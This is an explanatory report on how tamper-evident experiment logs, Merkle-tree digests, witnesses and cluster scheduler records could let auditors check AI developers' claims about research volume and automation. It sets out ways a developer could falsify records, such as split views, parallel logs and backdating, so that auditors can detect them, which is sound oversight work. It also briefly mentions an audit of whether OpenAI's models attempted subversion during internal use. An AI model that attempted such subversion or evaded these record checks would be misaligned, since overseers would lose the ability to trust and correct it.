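# Tamper-evident experiment logs and compute records as evidence of AI research activity

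## What developers report and what their records could show

Tamper-evident logs and compute records are evidence of how much research an AI developer does and what that research consists of. A tamper-evident log lets an outsider detect any later change to its entries. Compute records come from the software that queues jobs on a cluster of AI chips, and from the chips and power meters. Developers have their own reasons to keep such records, such as finding old results and planning hardware spending. Outsiders have few ways to check the figures that developers publish about their research, and these records could support those figures.

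Developers may publish the number of experiments they run, how they split computing power between kinds of work, or the share of research that AI systems carry out. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites Alphabet's statement that AI generates half of the new code at Google. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, cites Anthropic's measurements of how well its own models handle the open-ended tasks of its technical staff. In both cases the company produced the number and holds the material behind it. Outsiders must either trust the number or rely on an auditor, an independent party with enough access to check it.

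### Two measures that rest on compute

Chan and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, propose fourteen metrics for tracking how far AI systems have automated AI research and what effects this has. Two of the metrics depend directly on compute, the arithmetic that AI chips perform.

The compute-distribution metric is the amount of compute a company uses for each activity: pre-training (the initial training on a large body of data), later stages of training, evaluation, experiments, internal inference and external deployment. Internal inference means running a finished model for the company's own coding and research agents, while external deployment means running it for customers. An AI system that does research uses compute as it works, so a shift towards internal inference could be a sign of automation. Comparing internal inference with external deployment helps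 separate automation from growth, because a growing company uses more compute for everything. If internal use doubles while customer use stays flat, that suggests a change in how the company works. Even then the interpretation is uncertain, because efficiency gains can shrink one category and market conditions can move compute between customers and research.

The capital-share metric is compute spending on research as a percentage of all research spending, including labour. The percentage should rise as machines take over work from people, but Chan and colleagues acknowledge that it also changes for other reasons. Suppose a developer spends $6 billion on research compute and $4 billion on everything else, which gives a capital share of 60%. If the price of compute falls by 30% and the research stays the same, the share drops to 51%.

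The authors think it likely that frontier companies track compute "meticulously", for cost management and infrastructure planning, and they note that a pre-training run takes months of planning and dedicated hardware. They do not claim to have inspected any company's records. They see sorting the compute into categories as harder than tracking it, and suggest software that tags each job as a researcher submits it to the cluster. They also rate the compute split as highly sensitive, since a competitor could use it to work out how much hardware a company has and how productively it uses that hardware. Many frontier companies stopped disclosing their pre-training compute in 2024.

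The paper expresses less confidence that outsiders could verify the results, because companies would collect most of the fourteen metrics themselves. It suggests that third parties corroborate the numbers, as some already do for benchmark scores, or that companies hire outside organisations to collect the data under a standard protocol. It does not specify what the third parties would examine.

### Reasons to misreport, in both directions

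Chan and colleagues give the example of a developer that could understate how much of its research AI performs because it fears government intervention. They also expect companies to publish strong results for marketing and recruiting, and to omit weak ones. A company raising money on the promise of automated research also has an interest in reporting a high figure to investors. The same company can feel both pressures at once, and might give investors a higher figure than it gives a regulator.

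For a plain count of experiments, exaggeration and concealment call for different evidence. An auditor who suspects exaggeration can start with the developer's own list, draw entries at random, and ask for the code, outputs and compute behind each. If 5% of the entries are fictitious, a random sample of 50 will include at least one of them about 92% of the time. Sampling cannot detect concealment, because hidden experiments are not on the list. To check for concealment, the auditor needs to compare the total in the log with a total from another source, such as the amount of compute that the developer's chips could have supplied.

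A share is harder to check than a count, because a developer can raise or lower it either by omitting experiments or by adding trivial or invented ones. Suppose a developer ran 1,000 experiments in a quarter and AI systems directed 300 of them, a true share of 30%. Omitting 400 human-directed experiments from its records would raise the share to 50%, as would adding 400 trivial or invented AI-directed ones. Omitting 200 of the AI-directed experiments would lower it to 12.5%. An auditor who suspects an inflated share therefore has to look for missing human-directed experiments as well as invented AI-directed ones.

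A developer can also misreport without inventing or omitting jobs, by recording internal inference as customer traffic. Every listed job is real and the list is complete, but the reported split between internal and customer use is wrong.

### Hashes, signatures and units of compute

The technical proposals rely on two tools from cryptography. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of data. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns any file into 256 bits, and changing a single comma gives a very different result. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A developer can therefore give an auditor the hash of a record today, keep the record confidential, and show it a year later. If the hash still matches, the record has not changed.

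A signer uses a secret key to compute a digital signature from data, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this data. It doesn't show that the data are true, and the signer can later sign a different version. Anyone who steals the key can also use it to sign any data.

Compute is commonly measured in GPU-hours or FLOP. A GPU-hour is one hour during which a cluster reserves one AI chip for a job, whether or not the chip is busy. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. Cluster software naturally records GPU-hours, while Chan and colleagues define their compute split in FLOP. Converting between the two requires an assumption about the chips' speed. If a chip sustains 10^15 operations a second, one GPU-hour yields 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about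 28 million GPU-hours, or roughly twelve days on 100,000 chips. At half that speed, the same GPU-hours yield half the FLOP. The sustained speed depends on the chip and the program, and usually only the developer knows it.

### Five conditions between a log and a figure

Suppose a developer reports that it ran 12,000 experiments in a quarter and that AI systems directed 40% of them, and gives the auditor the log behind the claim. The log supports the claim only if five conditions hold.

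The log must not have been altered since the developer made the entries. Hashes can show whether it was, if the auditor or another outsider received a hash early enough.

A count of experiments must use a stated unit. A researcher who tries one training recipe with 50 different settings has run 50 programs but arguably one experiment. Without a fixed rule, a developer could honestly report the same quarter's work as 12,000 experiments or as a few hundred.

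A tamper-evident log is reliable evidence only if each entry was true when it was written. A developer that intends to deceive from the start can record a run that never happened and hash the entry immediately, and the log will pass every test for later alteration.

The log must be complete. If someone runs research on a rented cluster and never logs it, the log will have no gap, because no entry was removed.

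Finally, the developer must have correctly classified each run as research or customer service, and as AI-directed or human-directed. The 40% figure depends entirely on this classification. Cryptography helps least with this one of the five conditions, because the label records somebody's judgement about where an idea came from or who made the decisions.

Failing any one of these makes the figure wrong, and passing one is little evidence of passing the others. Three kinds of record could help with them. A tamper-evident log stores the developer's own entries with hashes that expose later edits. A cluster's job-queueing software keeps a scheduler record of who submitted each job, when it ran, on which machines and how it ended. Hardware evidence consists of usage statements that a chip signs with a key stored inside it, and measurements such as power draw.

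| Condition | Tamper-evident log | Scheduler record | Hardware evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | Yes, once an outsider holds a hash | Only if the developer also logs it with hashes | Yes for signed statements, while the key stays secret |
| Stated unit | Any unit the developer defines | Jobs and GPU-hours | Chip time, memory use, watts |
| True at the time of writing | No help by itself | Some: software makes the entry, but the developer controls the software | The most help, though only about the use of the chip |
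| Complete | Exposes removed entries, not work that nobody entered | Covers jobs that went through that scheduler | Covers the chips that report |
| Rightly classified | Fixes the label at the time of entry | Submitter and job name | At best the type of workload |

The columns are most useful together. An invented experiment in the log should have no matching job in the scheduler record, and a forged scheduler record should disagree with the chip measurements. A developer that wants to cheat has to keep several sets of records consistent, some of which it may not control. Combining the columns improves the bottom row much less. For example, a measurement of six hours of heavy chip use doesn't show the auditor whether a person or an AI system chose the experiment.

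### Who asks for such evidence

Most legal duties so far concern disclosure. The EU's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute for the systems it covers, according to Chan and colleagues. Under parts of that Act and under the California and New York laws, developers mainly assess and report on themselves, according to the law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). On 6 July 2026, Illinois's governor signed a law that goes further by requiring developers to hire an independent party to audit their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

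The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty from 2028 to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company near the threshold needs a compute record that spans several runs. Auditors may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, though the developer can require them to read the materials on its premises and forbid copies. They audit compliance with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports. Neither experiment logs nor compute records appear in the audit provisions. The Act also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but an invented count of experiments would break that rule only if it amounted to a statement about such risk. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s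 boss made the case for export controls* reports that the FRONTIER Act, a July 2026 bill in Congress, would also require annual compliance audits of larger developers and a separate auditing regime for the very largest.

Six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement, on 29 September 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The signatories agree to have an outside auditor or evaluator assess whether their safety controls, monitoring and detection work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't set up a common auditor or prescribe a single method.

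On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, which it presents as part of meeting that accord. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the terms in his newsletter thezvi, lists the assessors as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. It will assess, among other claims, whether models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and support for that claim depends on complete records. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date, and may sample saved versions of the model, transcripts of its behaviour in training and the run's monitoring records. This gives METR real access to internal records, but only for one selected run. Under the terms quoted, none of the four assessments includes counting OpenAI's experiments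 or comparing its scheduler records with a published figure. Mowshowitz argues that the arrangement falls well short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Three former OpenAI safety researchers whom he quotes say that it lets the company hide what it wants to hide.

IFP comes closest to asking for the figures themselves. Its 2026 report urges companies to publish how they divide their compute between types of training, other research and commercial use, along with the ratio of compute spent on AI-designed experiments to compute spent on human-designed ones. It opposes requiring this by law, and would reserve mandates for risk management, incident reports and similar matters. It also calls for public funding of technology that can verify how a data centre uses its chips, mainly so that rival companies or governments could trust each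 other to keep an agreement. It says none of this technology is mature, and that "barely 50 people" worldwide work on it even by some optimistic measures. If companies published these figures now, readers would mostly have to take them on trust.

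## Whether a log has been altered

A developer keeps its experiment log on its own machines, where its administrators can rewrite or delete any file. A tamper-proof log would prevent this. Vendors sell "write once, read many" storage for the purpose, but most products enforce the rule in software on ordinary hard disks. Oprea and Bowers warn in *Authentic Time-Stamps for Archival Storage* that an insider with full access to the system can easily defeat this protection.

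A tamper-evident log makes alterations detectable but does not prevent them. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) designed one for use when nobody trusts the party running it. They consider it impractical to stop that party from destroying or altering records in its own custody, so auditors instead demand proofs that old entries are still in place and unchanged. At least one auditor has to be honest, and auditors have to check often enough that the developer cannot predict which parts of the log will go unchecked.

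### A chain of three experiments

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. Suppose a researcher makes three short training runs with different learning rates, which set how far a model's parameters move at each step, and records each run's final loss, a measure of the model's errors. H(a, b) denotes the hash of a and b joined end to end.

| Entry | Record | Stored hash |
| --- | --- | --- |
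| 1 | Run 1, learning rate 0.001, loss 2.41 | C1 = H(record 1) |
| 2 | Run 2, learning rate 0.003, loss 2.63 | C2 = H(C1, record 2) |
| 3 | Run 3, learning rate 0.01, loss 3.08 | C3 = H(C2, record 3) |

Later the developer changes the loss of run 2 from 2.63 to 2.13, which makes run 2 look like the best of the three. Anyone who recomputes H(C1, record 2) now gets a different value from the stored C2. C1 still matches, because it doesn't depend on run 2. If the developer replaces C2 with the new value, the stored C3 no longer matches, because it was computed from the old C2. To hide the edit, the developer has to replace C2, C3 and, in a longer chain, every hash after them.

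A developer that alters an entry can easily rebuild the chain, because it holds all the records. The hash function is public, and a laptop can recompute a chain of 12,000 entries in well under a second. The rebuilt chain passes every internal test. Signing each hash doesn't help, because the developer holds the signing key and can sign the new values. An auditor who first sees the chain at the end of the quarter can confirm only that it is internally consistent.

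The chain becomes useful evidence when someone outside the company has a copy of C3. The developer can't find a different set of records that produces the same C3 without breaking the hash function, so an auditor who holds this 32-byte value can detect any later change to the three entries.

Checking one entry in a hash chain can require many other records, though. An auditor who holds the hash of entry 12,000 and wants to verify entry 200 has to recompute the chain from entry 200 onwards, so the developer also has to send all 11,800 later records, many of them confidential. Chaining hashes of the records would keep the contents private, but the auditor would still need 11,800 hashes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach estimate that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that it contains one randomly chosen event. Their own structure needs about 3 kilobytes.

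### Merkle trees

To build a Merkle tree for a log of eight runs, the developer hashes each record to get h1 to h8. The developer then hashes these in pairs and keeps hashing the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains.

```
                 root
             /          \
        h1234            h5678
        /   \            /   \
     h12     h34      h56     h78
     / \     / \      / \     / \
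    h1  h2  h3  h4   h5  h6  h7  h8
```

Here h12 is H(h1, h2), h1234 is H(h12, h34), and so on. Changing run 3 changes h3, h34, h1234 and the root. The developer signs the root together with the number of entries, and this signed value is the log digest, which represents the whole log at one moment.

An inclusion proof shows that a record is in the log that a digest summarizes. For run 3, the developer sends the record and the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor hashes the record to get h3, combines it with h4 to get h34, combines that with h12 to get h1234, and combines that with h5678. If the result equals the root in the digest, run 3 is in the log with exactly these contents. The auditor learns nothing about the other seven runs except these three hashes.

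An inclusion proof for a log with 1,048,576 entries contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with 32-byte hashes, because the log's hash tree has 20 levels above its records. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof.

This makes random inspection practical. An auditor who wants to examine 50 of 12,000 entries can obtain the digest first and then choose the positions at random. The developer must produce the record at each position along with 14 hashes, about 22 kilobytes of hashes in all. It can't replace an unfavorable entry, because it signed the digest before it knew which entries the auditor would choose.

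A consistency proof shows that a newer log contains all of an older one, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose the auditor saved the root, h1234, when the log had four runs, and the log now has eight. The developer then needs to send only one hash, h5678. The auditor hashes h1234 and h5678 together and checks that the result matches the new root. If the developer had deleted or edited any of the first four runs after the auditor saved the root, it could not produce a hash that passes this check.

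The proof is short when a log grows from four runs to eight, because the old tree is the left half of the new one. A log that grows from three runs to four needs a longer proof, because its old root, H(h12, h3), doesn't appear in the new tree. The developer sends h12, h3 and h4, and the auditor uses them to rebuild both roots. Crosby and Wallach show that a proof between any two sizes needs at most two hashes per level of the tree, which is at most 1,280 bytes for a log of a million entries.

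Merkle trees had long been used to protect fixed data. Crosby and Wallach extended them so that the tree can grow while an untrusted party runs it, and so that successive versions can be compared efficiently.

A plain Merkle tree is poor at showing that something is absent from the log. *Verifiable Data Structures* (Eijdenberg, Laurie and Cutter, 2015) calls such proofs impractical because the auditor would have to check every entry. Crosby and Wallach partly solve this by attaching labels to the entries and passing them up the tree. If the developer flags each AI-directed run, every branch containing a flagged run also carries the flag, and the hashes cover the flags. An auditor can then ask for all flagged runs and confirm that each branch the developer left out carries no flag. The developer could still flag a run wrongly or fail to pass a flag up the tree, and the auditor would find this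 only by inspecting an entry below that point.

### Forward integrity

Sometimes the person who tampers with a log isn't acting for the company. An intruder may want to remove traces of a break-in, or an employee may want to make old results look better. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee addressed this case with a property called forward integrity, which means that someone who takes over the logging machine cannot forge entries written before the takeover. Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey built a well-known scheme around the same idea, and Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* describes and criticises that scheme.

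The scheme uses a message authentication code, a short tag that only someone with a secret key can compute. The logging machine and a trusted server first agree on a secret key, A0. For each entry, the machine computes the next hash in a chain and then a tag for that hash with its current key. It then runs the key through a one-way function, a calculation that nobody can practically reverse, to get the next key, and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in at entry 5,000 finds only the current key, and can compute all later keys from it but not the earlier ones. The server kept A0, so it can regenerate every key and check every tag.

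Ma and Tsudik identify two weaknesses. An intruder can delete the last entries before the break-in, often the most incriminating ones, because the server has no record of how many entries there should be. If the server checks only the final tag, an intruder can also change older records, rebuild the hash chain, and write a valid final tag with the current key. The change goes undetected until the server has the full log and checks every tag. Ma and Tsudik propose combining all the tags into one running value and erasing the individual tags. An intruder can't remove an entry's contribution from that value without knowing the entry's tag.

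None of this stops a logger that was dishonest from the start. The scheme relies on the logging machine to erase its old keys, and the developer controls the machine. A dishonest developer can keep a copy of A0, regenerate every later key, write a new history and attach valid tags, which the trusted server would accept. Crosby and Wallach therefore reject the assumption of an initially honest logger. Forward integrity helps protect a developer's records from its own staff and from hackers, but an auditor who doubts the developer's published figures needs something that the developer cannot recompute.

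### Digests held outside the company

In the early 1990s Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed a way to date a digital document without revealing it. The author sends the document's hash to a timestamping service, and the service signs the hash together with the current time. The scheme links each timestamp to earlier ones by hashes, much like a hash chain, to stop the service from inserting a false date later.

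Oprea and Bowers extend this to a company's whole archive. A company server keeps a tree of document hashes and, at the end of each round, sends one 32-byte digest to an outside party, which only has to store it safely. Their example is a drug company that learns of a competitor's discovery and wants to backdate its own technical papers. An AI developer might similarly want to backdate a safety evaluation to before a model's release. If an outsider holds the digests from that period, the developer cannot produce a valid proof that the evaluation was in the log at the time.

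Outside digests also expose a developer that rebuilds its log. The new version will be internally consistent, but the developer won't be able to prove that it is consistent with any old digest that covers an altered entry. Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures*, a guide to software for public logs, requires auditors to save digests, because otherwise an operator could change a record and recalculate the whole tree without anyone noticing.

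Digests don't stop a developer from giving old work a later date. Oprea and Bowers point out that timestamps prevent backdating but not forward-dating, because an author can get several timestamps for the same document. A developer could recreate the records of an old experiment in a later quarter. Changing a single character would give the new record a different hash, so it would look like a new entry.

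If only one auditor holds the digests, a developer can also show different versions of the log to different people, which is called a split view or fork. Suppose it gives its investors a log in which AI systems directed half the experiments and its regulator a log in which they directed 30%. Each version grows consistently, so each recipient's consistency proofs succeed.

Outsiders can detect a split view by comparing digests. If the investors and the regulator hold digests that cover the same number of entries but have different roots, both signed with the developer's key, they can prove that the developer signed two histories. If the digests cover different numbers of entries, the investors and the regulator can demand a consistency proof, which the developer won't be able to supply for conflicting histories. Crosby and Wallach suggest that recipients share digests with one another, or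 that the developer publish them where everyone sees the same copy, such as in a newspaper.

A witness makes this comparison routinely. It stores the last digest it saw from a log, and when the developer submits a new one, it asks for a consistency proof and countersigns only if the proof succeeds. It doesn't need to see any experiments. An auditor can then refuse any digest without enough countersignatures. If three of five witnesses must sign each digest, two conflicting digests would need six signatures in total, so at least one witness would have to sign both. The protection would be much weaker if all five witnesses depended on the developer for money.

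### What outside digests leave open

An outside digest does not protect against entries that were false from the start. Crosby and Wallach's conference slides list this among the system's limitations, saying it cannot prevent "junk" from entering the log. The developer can also revise recent entries freely until the next digest leaves the company.

The developer could also keep two logs, signing each with a different key, sending out both sets of digests on time and having witnesses countersign them. One log might contain every run, while the other omits most of the human-directed ones. At the end of the quarter, the developer shows the auditor whichever log supports the figure it wants to publish. The witnesses find nothing wrong, because each log is consistent with its own earlier versions. A fork under a single key would have exposed the developer, but logs signed with different keys are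 treated as separate logs, so differences between them are not evidence of a fork.

To prevent this, the auditor has to establish in advance which log the developer will use. The developer can register one public key with the auditor before the first run and agree to report figures only from that log. Witnesses can publish lists of the logs they countersign, so that a second log under the same company's name would attract attention. A developer could still register the other log through a subsidiary, or under no name at all, and show it to a different audience. It would have to start that log early, since it can't create one in December with digests from October, but maintaining a spare log costs little. A log with missing runs should also account for less compute than the developer's chips supplied.

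Someone who steals a signing key can sign a new digest and backdate it, which casts doubt even on records dated years before the theft. *Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), a draft proposal for signed records of what AI systems did with each request, acknowledges this problem. In its format, the issuer controls both the key and the timestamp, so a valid record shows only what the issuer signed. The draft suggests append-only logs, witnesses and public records of key changes as remedies.

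The developer itself could exploit this uncertainty by claiming that an embarrassing old log was forged with a stolen key. A witness's copy of the hash from before the alleged theft would settle both cases. Chueayen also notes that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could forge the signatures used in the draft, while SHA-256 hashes would remain useful against known attacks. For records that must last many years, an outsider's dated copy of the hash is therefore better evidence than the developer's signature.

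### Certificate Transparency

Certificate Transparency has used these techniques on a large scale since 2013 to log the certificates that identify websites. When a browser connects to a bank's site, it checks a certificate in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a particular key belongs to the bank's domain. Before 2013, according to *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* (McPherrin, 2025), an authority could issue a false certificate, by mistake or after an intrusion, without anyone noticing. A team led by Google therefore created public logs of certificates.

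Certificate authorities submit each certificate to several logs, whose operators return signed receipts and publish signed digests. Browsers generally reject a certificate that lacks receipts from approved logs. Monitors, run by security companies and researchers, download all the entries, recompute the roots and compare them with the digests. Domain owners can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

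Browser makers decide which certificate logs to accept. According to *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs* (Acer, 2025), Chrome requires 99% availability and 100% correctness from its approved logs, and its own monitor checks in near real time that certificates are included and that the trees are consistent. McPherrin notes that running a log doesn't require a formal audit, because outsiders can judge the log's correctness by observing it.

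An experiment log can't copy this arrangement exactly. Certificates are public anyway, but experiments are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so only a few auditors could read the entries. Certificate authorities also have a strong reason to log everything because browsers block sites with unlogged certificates, whereas an experiment works just as well if it is never logged.

#### One flipped bit

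The failure of Yeti 2022, a log run by the certificate company DigiCert, is a reason not to treat a broken hash as proof of fraud. The fullest account is *How Certificate Transparency Logs Fail and Why It's OK* (agwa.name, 2021) by Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitor called Cert Spotter. On 30 June 2021, his monitor computed a root hash from the log's first 65,569,149 entries, and it did not match the one DigiCert had signed. Google's monitoring also detected the problem.

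Andrew Ayer traced the mismatch to entry 65,562,066. DigiCert reported that the entry had "shifted one bit" before DigiCert signed the digest. Ayer then flipped each of the correct hash's 256 bits in turn and found that one of the altered hashes was in the tree. The two hashes in his message to the project's mailing list differ only in the last bit of the first byte, which had changed from 10110111 to 10110110.

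DigiCert couldn't repair the log by signing a corrected digest, because it had already signed one for that number of entries and the two would have conflicted. Nor could it find a certificate that matched the wrong hash. After an earlier fault in a log called Nimbus 2018, the operator had been able to correct the entries it served so that they matched the signed digests. Chrome stopped accepting new receipts from Yeti 2022 on 21 July 2021. Hardware faults or even cosmic rays can flip a bit, and O'Brien (2021), in *Retiring DigiCert Yeti2022 Log in Chrome*, wrote that there was no evidence that DigiCert was at fault.

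The fault in DigiCert's log initially looked the same as tampering. DigiCert was cleared because the hash in the tree differed from the certificate's hash by only one bit, whereas editing the certificate would have changed about half of the bits. The same test would limit what a developer could gain by flipping a bit on purpose and blaming the hardware. Only the original record has a hash one bit away from the value in the tree, so the developer couldn't pass off a different record as the damaged one.

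Website visitors noticed nothing, because one failed log couldn't invalidate a certificate that followed the browsers' rules. In 2021 Chrome and Apple required each certificate to have two to five receipts from logs that were approved when they issued them, with at least one from a log that was still approved.

Logs have failed often enough for this precaution to matter. Ayer's *Learning from Certificate Transparency Log Failures* counts 23 failures between 2016 and 2025, 16 of them fatal to the log. It attributes six to logs that accepted certificates before adding them to the tree, six to unsuitable storage, two to cosmic rays and one to a security breach. In 2016 an operator reused a log's key for a test log and so signed inconsistent digests, which looks the same as a deliberate split view. Four causes are unknown, and the list includes no operator that rewrote its log on purpose. This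 is weak evidence about what an AI developer would do, though, because the operators of certificate logs have little to gain from rewriting them.

#### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Under the original design, a receipt was only a promise to add the certificate within a set time, commonly 24 hours. Six of the failures on Ayer's list involved logs that issued receipts and then never added the certificates, and he links five to the delay between the two steps. A newer design, the Static CT API, stores the log as files that anyone can download, and it encourages operators to add an entry before they issue a receipt. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit certificate authority, runs software called Sunlight that always adds the entry first.

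Chrome began accepting receipts from such logs in March 2025 and requires them to add entries within one minute, according to DeBlasio (2025), in *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*. At first, it also required at least one receipt from a log of the old type. DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed dropping this requirement that November because three operators already had approved logs of the new type. Let's Encrypt has shut down its old logs. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, set the final date at 28 February 2026.

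A larger change, proposed in the draft internet standard *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), would build logging into the certificate itself. This is meant to reduce the overhead of logging as certificates become shorter-lived and quantum-resistant signatures make them bigger. Chrome requires companies in its test programme to run a "mirroring cosigner", a server that keeps a copy of other participants' logs and countersigns them. In the test, Chrome rejects some certificates unless they carry one of these countersignatures. Google (2026) plans to invite existing log operators to help launch the public version in early 2027.

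The old system relied on monitors to find a split view after it had occurred, while the new one requires an independent copy before acceptance. An auditor of an experiment log could likewise ignore any figure whose digest no witness had countersigned.

### Designing an experiment log

An experiment log could use the same kind of tree, with the developer's own records as entries. To be useful as evidence, the log needs at least two entries for each run, one before the run starts and one after it ends.

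| When the developer writes it | What the entry contains | What it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the run starts | Run number, scheduler job number, hashes of the code, settings and data, the submitter, the purpose, and whether a person or an AI system chose the run | Dropping or relabelling a run once its result is known |
| When the run ends | Number of the start entry, end time, how the run ended, GPU-hours, hash of the outputs | Replacing the outputs later |
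| When someone finds a mistake | Number of the wrong entry, the corrected value, the reason, who made the correction | Silent edits |

The start entry matters most, because a developer that logs only finished runs can wait for the results and record the ones it likes. If the developer also logs each run when it starts, others can see when an end entry is missing and ask why. The start entry should also record who is directing the run. People will sometimes label runs wrongly, so the log needs a way to correct mistakes. In a tamper-evident log, the developer corrects a mistake by adding a new entry, and the old one remains.

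The developer can keep the full records in-house and put only their hashes in the tree, but hashing alone doesn't keep simple records secret. If a record contains little more than a learning rate and a model name, someone who sees its hash can hash likely combinations until one matches. Chueayen warns of the same problem with short requests to AI systems. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this, provided the developer stores the number and shows it to the auditor with the record.

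The developer also has to define exactly how software turns a record into bytes. Programs may write the same number as 1 or 1.0, and the two forms have different hashes, so an unaltered record could fail its check years later. Chueayen's draft forbids signing numbers smaller than 0.0001 directly, because common programs write them differently. Researchers often use learning rates of 0.00001, so an experiment log should store such values as text in a fixed format.

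The log server should confirm an entry only after it has added the entry to the tree and stored a newly signed digest. Ayer recommends this for certificate logs, and thinks that combining it with simpler storage and protection against configuration mistakes would have prevented between 12 and 18 of the 23 failures. A cluster could be set to start a job only after the log server confirms the job's entry.

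The interval between outgoing digests determines how much history the developer can still rewrite. A developer that runs 12,000 experiments a quarter, or about 130 a day, and sends one digest a quarter can write the whole quarter's log just before the digest is due. With monthly digests it can still rewrite up to 4,000 runs, with daily digests about 130, and with hourly digests five or six.

The interval should also be shorter than the typical run. A developer that sends one digest a day could start 20 half-hour runs in the morning, see which ones fail, and delete their start entries before sending the digest. Digests every ten minutes would prevent this for half-hour runs. At roughly 100 bytes for each hash and signature, they would total about 1.3 megabytes a quarter. For training runs that last weeks, daily digests are enough.

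Digests should go out on a fixed schedule, even when the log hasn't changed. Otherwise the developer can delay an inconvenient digest and claim that nothing had changed. Each digest should state the number of entries, so that nobody can cut off the end of the log without being noticed. A witness that receives this number every ten minutes can follow the pace of the developer's research, so the developer may want witnesses that are bound to secrecy and do no business with its competitors.

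The Yeti case is a reason to keep a second copy of the log on separate hardware, under its own key. The developer has to register both logs with the auditor at the start, or the auditor won't be able to tell the backup from a parallel log kept for another purpose. If either log fails, the developer should report it at once, keep the damaged log for inspection, and open a new log whose first entry contains the last valid digest of the old one. The auditor can then compare the damaged log with the surviving copy entry by entry. A single entry whose hash is off by one bit suggests a hardware fault, but a different record at the same position needs an explanation.

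## What counts as an experiment

An auditor could have a complete and unaltered log and still not know how many experiments the developer ran, because AI researchers use "experiment" for units of very different sizes. This section defines five terms. A hypothesis is the claim a researcher wants to test, such as that a higher learning rate improves a certain model. A sweep is a group of runs that test the hypothesis with different settings. A run is one execution of a program with fixed code, data and settings. An attempt is one try at completing a run, so a run that crashes and starts again has two attempts. A job is a request for machines sent to the cluster's scheduler.

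### One sweep, several counts

Suppose a researcher compares four learning rates. Results vary by chance, so the researcher tests each rate with three random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's initial parameters and the order of its training data. Two runs crash and start again from the beginning. After each run, five evaluation jobs test the finished model on different benchmarks.

| Unit | Count | Calculation |
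| --- | --- | --- |
| Hypothesis or sweep | 1 | One question about learning rates |
| Run | 12 | 4 learning rates × 3 seeds |
| Attempt | 14 | 12 runs + 2 restarts |
| Job | 74 | 14 attempts + 12 × 5 evaluations |

If an AI agent does all this inside one long reservation of machines, the scheduler has a single job record.

The choice of unit also changes the share of research that AI appears to perform. Suppose a person designs the sweep and launches the 14 training attempts, and an AI agent launches the 60 evaluations. The agent then launched 81% of the jobs but none of the training runs. If each completed training run uses 80 GPU-hours, each of the two crashed attempts uses 40 and each evaluation uses half a GPU-hour, the agent's jobs account for 2.8% of the sweep's 1,070 GPU-hours.

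Large training runs are also difficult to count because staff may change the settings partway through. Chan and colleagues note that monitoring these runs can involve rules of thumb and unplanned interventions. If staff lower the learning rate halfway through and continue from a saved copy of the model, a developer could count the result as one run or two.

### A job's path through Slurm

SchedMD develops Slurm, a widely used open-source scheduler. A researcher usually submits a job as a short script that states how many machines it needs, for how long, and what to launch on them. Slurm's central controller numbers the job, puts it in a queue, and allocates machines to it when its turn comes and suitable ones are free. SchedMD's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a Slurm job as "just a resource allocation", which is very different from a scientific experiment.

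Inside the allocation, the researcher can launch programs as steps. One step can use all the machines, or several can each use a part (SchedMD, *Quick Start User Guide*). Slurm stores one record for the job and others for its steps (SchedMD, *Job Launch Design Guide*). Some of these steps are bookkeeping, such as the tracking step that Slurm creates automatically and the step for the submitted script, both of which NVIDIA lists in a guide for its own users. A job that launches one program as a step can therefore produce four rows: the job, the tracking step, the script and the program. An auditor who counted each row as an experiment could find 296 experiments in the sweep above.

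When the job ends, the controller logs how it ended and sends the record to a program called SlurmDBD, which writes it to an ordinary MySQL or MariaDB database. The auditor can then read the record with the `sacct` command.

| Field | Use to an auditor | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User and account | Shows which login submitted the job and which team or budget it ran under | An agent can use a person's login |
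| Job name and submission command | May identify the project | The researcher chooses the name |
| Submit, start and end times | Give the job's length and its place in the quarter | Requeuing a job resets its submit time |
| Machines and allocated resources | Give GPU-hours, when combined with the length | The cluster has to be set up to track GPUs |
| State and exit code | Separate completed, failed, cancelled and timed-out jobs | "Completed" means only that the programs ended without reporting an error |
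| Restarts | Shows how often the job went back into the queue | Doesn't count a crashed job that the researcher submitted again as a new one |
| SLUID | Identifies each execution of a job, even if the job number stays the same | Changes after a restart or a change in the job's size |

A Slurm job record doesn't contain the experiment's hypothesis or result. A training run that produces a useless model is still marked "completed" if the program exits normally. Slurm keeps the submitted script only if an administrator has turned that option on, and the script often just names a larger program stored elsewhere. The record contains the output file's name but not its contents.

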